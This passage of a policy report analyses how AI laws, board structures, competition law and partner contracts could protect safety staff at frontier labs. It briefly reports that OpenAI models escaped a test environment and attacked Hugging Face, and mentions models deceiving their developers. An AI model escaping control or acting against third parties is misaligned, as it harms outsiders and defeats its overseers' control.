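SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped control. The Google employees' warnings that Bard gave dangerous scuba diving advice would not have met this definition, because any deaths would have occurred in separate incidents. The Microsoft staff memo about Image Creator would have fallen even further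 short.

Even the attack on Hugging Face may not have counted as a critical safety incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists four kinds of incident. Two require someone to have suffered injury or loss, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer but excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test that prompted them to hack.

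SB 53 protects any employee, including those outside the safety team, who reports a breach of the law itself. An employee who thinks the company is ignoring its published framework can therefore go to the attorney general. If the law had applied in 2023, it might have helped someone in the position of Mira Murati, who doubted that a model was exempt from review, but only if OpenAI's framework had promised that review.

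LawAI identifies several other gaps. Contractors have no protection, although labs often hire them for red teaming. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change anything. The labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. At its August 2026 revenue, OpenAI earned that much about every eight seconds. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover damages and legal fees, so the threat of a suit is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

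One advocate told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protection down to certain staff and certain threats. Luskin (2025) also faulted the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with protecting internal reports and making employers post workers' rights at work. Both assessments are reasonable, because the law makes a researcher with evidence about biological weapons much safer but does almost nothing for a colleague who works on fairness.

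The law may also cover few companies. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue test. Others may qualify but not have published how much compute they use. A company that only resells or adapts a lab's model does not qualify. Microsoft's reviewers would therefore have no special protection for reporting a danger in an OpenAI model unless Microsoft trained a large enough model of its own.

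### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Under both laws, harm counts as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

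Safety staff in New York may benefit more from the state's older whistleblower law than from RAISE. The older law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a substantial danger to public health even if the company has broken no law. A contract red teamer in New York therefore has protection that one in San Francisco lacks. RAISE requires faster incident reports, but these come after the harm, and in most of the documented cases the reviewers needed a say before a launch.

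In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation, to give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

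This is the closest any rule now in force comes to protecting a safety team's budget. In a dispute like the one over the Superalignment team's compute, a regulator could ask OpenAI what the team had requested and why that was more than the team needed. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

But the code sets no number for "appropriate", so a company can argue that a small team with good software needs little. It also covers only the most capable models and the most severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused but still has to comply with the AI Act.

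CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these state and international rules that companies should have to write and publish safety frameworks. Such rules are easy to update because the companies do most of the drafting. But this also means that a law enforcing a company's framework accepts any clause that lets the company lower its safeguards when a competitor lacks them. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard for this reason, met its own conditions and announced the change, it would probably be complying with SB 53. In February 2026, two months after the law took effect, Anthropic was likewise able to drop its promise to pause because it published its reasons.

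### The proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI safety staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would, and it would fill two of the gaps in SB 53. It would cover former employees and contractors, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It would also protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger that is not yet illegal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. If an OpenAI employee had warned the government before the Hugging Face attack that the test environment was weak, they would have had a much better claim under this bill than under SB 53.

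*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals to regulate the developers. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. That version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk reports, audits and incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not signed on to it. The July text, published by Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), refers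 to a developer's governance practices as well as its framework, so a check might cover how a company runs its safety reviews.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. A company that skipped an internal review would still have to satisfy an outside body that was not bound by the company's launch date. The Act could have stopped Microsoft's India test only if a small trial counted as a release.

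The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published as a discussion draft on 2 December, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, so the tests would cover models that might never reach a release review. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, as OpenAI's took against Hugging Face. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties and emergency powers.

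An embedded government evaluator could be a useful ally for an internal safety team, because the evaluator would see the same results and could act on them without risking a bonus or a job. But a company might employ fewer testers of its own because the government was testing for it. Laufer and colleagues found a similar effect in their model, in which a rule for one company let its partner do less. Apart from its emergency powers, the draft would also take 18 months to come into force, and OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 only a month after GPT-6.

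Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would protect whistleblowers and require outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk on roughly the scale SB 53 uses. The bill would also override some state laws, whereas the three proposals would override only weaker ones.

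Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown. The bill may not cover the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

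| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What safety staff would gain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Protection for reporting catastrophic risks and a route to the board | Protection for contractors; any minimum for staff or compute |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published commitments they can cite | A say over launches |
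| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | A claim to appropriate resources | A figure for those resources |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Protection for contractors, former staff and warnings about legal dangers | Power inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; under revision | Independent checks they can use in arguments with managers | Binding federal safety standards |
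| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Outside approval before release | Government testers inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working alongside them | Most provisions for 18 months |

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so stronger bills have a better chance in 2027. President Trump prefers voluntary promises. In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia under which internal and external auditors would assess safety (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The White House has told frontier developers to hire the external auditors by 31 December.

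Trump called the accord "morally binding". Schiff replied in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary rules to last, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Armstrong and colleagues' race model describes the same problem. Still, the accord includes Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call.

### Paperwork without influence

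All these laws depend on people inside the company to run the tests, write the reports and notice the breaches. Ahlawat and colleagues warn that such rules will work only if those people have power over products. They point to the precedent of privacy, where companies appointed chief privacy officers, set up internal audits and produced many documents. But they cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that companies kept privacy staff away from product decisions and that regulators accepted the documents as evidence of protection.

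AI safety could easily go the same way. A company could publish an excellent framework and file every quarterly summary on time, yet still give its testers only one week. Decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, might even grow, because staff who used to argue with product managers would be busy writing reports for regulators.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal requirements were the best argument ethics staff had, so much depends on what the law requires. If a company only has to file a risk assessment, anyone who can write one can meet the requirement. If it also had to show the regulator which findings the safety team raised, who overruled them and why, managers would have a reason to listen before overruling the team.

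### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Boards can also overrule managers. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

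OpenAI could not easily have restructured without the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both oversee charities. They agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh shareholders' profits.
- The committee stays with the non-profit. Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see its safety information.
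- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in governance.

The first condition matters most for a safety team under commercial pressure. At least on paper, directors cannot reject the team's advice on the grounds that a delay would hurt the share price. The power to halt a release would have been valuable with GPT-4o, when testers had about a week and leaders had already set the launch date.

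The committee's weakness is that its members are part-time and learn most of what they know from the managers they oversee. Even with the power to stop a launch, a committee would have been no better informed than the directors were in 2022, when Sam Altman reportedly gave them a wrong account of what the joint board with Microsoft had approved. SB 53 could help because it requires quarterly reports to the directors on concerns that staff raise anonymously.

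Saachi Jain, OpenAI's acting head of safety systems, gave the public explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation doesn't show that the committee has used its power. The committee may not need to use it often, because a safety lead who can credibly threaten to take a dispute there has a stronger position even if the committee never votes.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

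Anthropic protects its mission by limiting who chooses its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that gave it, in stages, the right to elect a majority of the board. Trustees choose their own successors.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so neither can replace directors who side with the safety team, as a large investor in an ordinary company might. The trust also takes part in decisions about whether to go ahead with a model because of the risks rivals pose, and its trustees hold no shares that would rise in value if they agreed.

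The trust also has limits. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of voting shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Trustees elect directors but do not run the company, so a researcher whose manager rejects a finding is several steps away from them. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although the trustees may have agreed with the change.

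It also offers little protection against the pressure an investor can apply as a supplier or reseller. A director whom no investor can dismiss still has to worry about losing sales made through the cloud companies.

### What competition law can and cannot do

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships closely, but not for their effects on safety. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a deal only if one company gains enough influence over another and the target is large enough, so it first had to decide whether each partnership met those tests.

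In its three main reviews of AI partnerships, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) never reached the question of whether a deal would substantially reduce competition. It decided in September 2024 that Anthropic's British business was too small for it to review Amazon's investment, and two months later that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, after more than a year, it found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control.

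Competition authorities could have considered safety only indirectly. If the companies had been competing on safety testing, an authority might treat weaker testing as a fall in quality, as it might with worse privacy. Neither the CMA's reviews nor the FTC's staff report in the United States would have covered whether Microsoft's investment had shrunk a safety team.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework for a National AI Charter Act goes much further. It would ban companies from owning stakes in one another and from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company.

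Separation would end the pressure that a partner can put on a lab's safety staff, but it might also make the race riskier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that owns part of its rival loses less by coming second and so takes fewer risks. Separation would remove that effect, along with much of the labs' funding.

Competition law can also hinder safety, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models by six months could look like an agreement to restrict output.

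Saying that the delay was for safety might not make it legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that the society could not justify the rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

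There is good reason for this strictness. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the charge. AI labs could likewise agree on a low safety standard and stop competing for customers on safety.

Labs can still share test methods, set technical standards through an open process and each decide on their own to slow down. A bipartisan bill would also let them share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour, according to Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026). None of this clearly permits labs to agree on a pause.

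A government order would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same order are not conspiring. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the inputs it uses to develop them. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, had asked the government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. A limit that binds every lab would support safety teams by removing the argument that a delay only helps competitors.

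### Terms that partners could adopt

Partners can protect safety staff through their contracts without waiting for Congress. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement twice between October 2025 and April 2026, and either company could have asked for terms that protected its reviewers.

**A release veto.** The Deployment Safety Board, the joint Microsoft-OpenAI body that reviews frontier models, has no published rule for disagreements. A contract could bar either company from releasing a model until both have approved it, and define a release to include small tests like the one in India. It would also need a penalty, such as suspending the licence, because without one OpenAI could not have stopped a partner that already had the model.

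A partner with a veto could also delay a rival's product, which could interest competition authorities. The companies could limit vetoes to listed risks, require written evidence and let an outside expert settle disputes within two weeks.

A reseller could insist on a right to test, under which the supplier delivers each model a fixed time before launch, along with its own test results and a version without external filters. With this right, Microsoft would not have had to start testing Grok 4 before xAI had published its model card. The same right would also help reviewers of Claude, which Microsoft sells in its catalogue without evaluating it.

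A buyer's right to test a lab's unreleased model would expose that model to a company that may be building its own. This risk is realistic, since the FTC found that one cloud company planned to train models on its partner's outputs. To reduce it, testers could work on the lab's computers and be barred from sharing results with their own company's model developers. The right is also useless if the buyer lacks the staff to do the testing.

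**A fixed share of compute.** A cloud company could reserve part of the capacity it sells to a lab for that lab's safety team. The amount depends heavily on whether the promise is a share of the lab's compute at the start of the deal or of each year's supply. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year of a four-year deal and its supply doubles every year, for a total of 1,500 units. If the safety team is promised 20% of the starting compute, it gets 20 units a year, or 80 in total. That is about 5% of everything the lab used, and only 2.5% in the final year. If the team is promised 20% of each year's supply, it gets 300 units in total. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was of the first kind.

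Labs could get around either version by labeling ordinary work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the boundary is unclear. A reserved share also does not give testers more time. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share reduced risk far less than limiting compute for capability research.

The contract could require each company to name a safety lead who reports to its board rather than through the product line, can contact the other company's safety lead directly, and can be removed only with the board's approval. Murati had to find out for herself that OpenAI's top lawyer disagreed with Altman. Under such a term, Microsoft's safety lead could also have asked the lawyer.

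Banking offers a precedent, since American rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. Under Jayapal's framework, each AI company would similarly have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and a technical safety specialist on its board.

Independence can, however, distance safety staff from developers. Google's responsibility team feared losing touch with Gemini's developers when the company moved it out of DeepMind in 2026. A safety lead outside the product line would need both staff who still work beside the developers and a guaranteed right to see models during training.

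All four terms have the same enforcement problem. Only the companies that signed a contract can normally enforce it, and both may prefer an early launch to a legal dispute. Safety staff would not be parties to it and might never see it. The companies could make the terms harder to ignore by publishing them, or by giving an outside auditor a copy and the right to report a breach to both boards.
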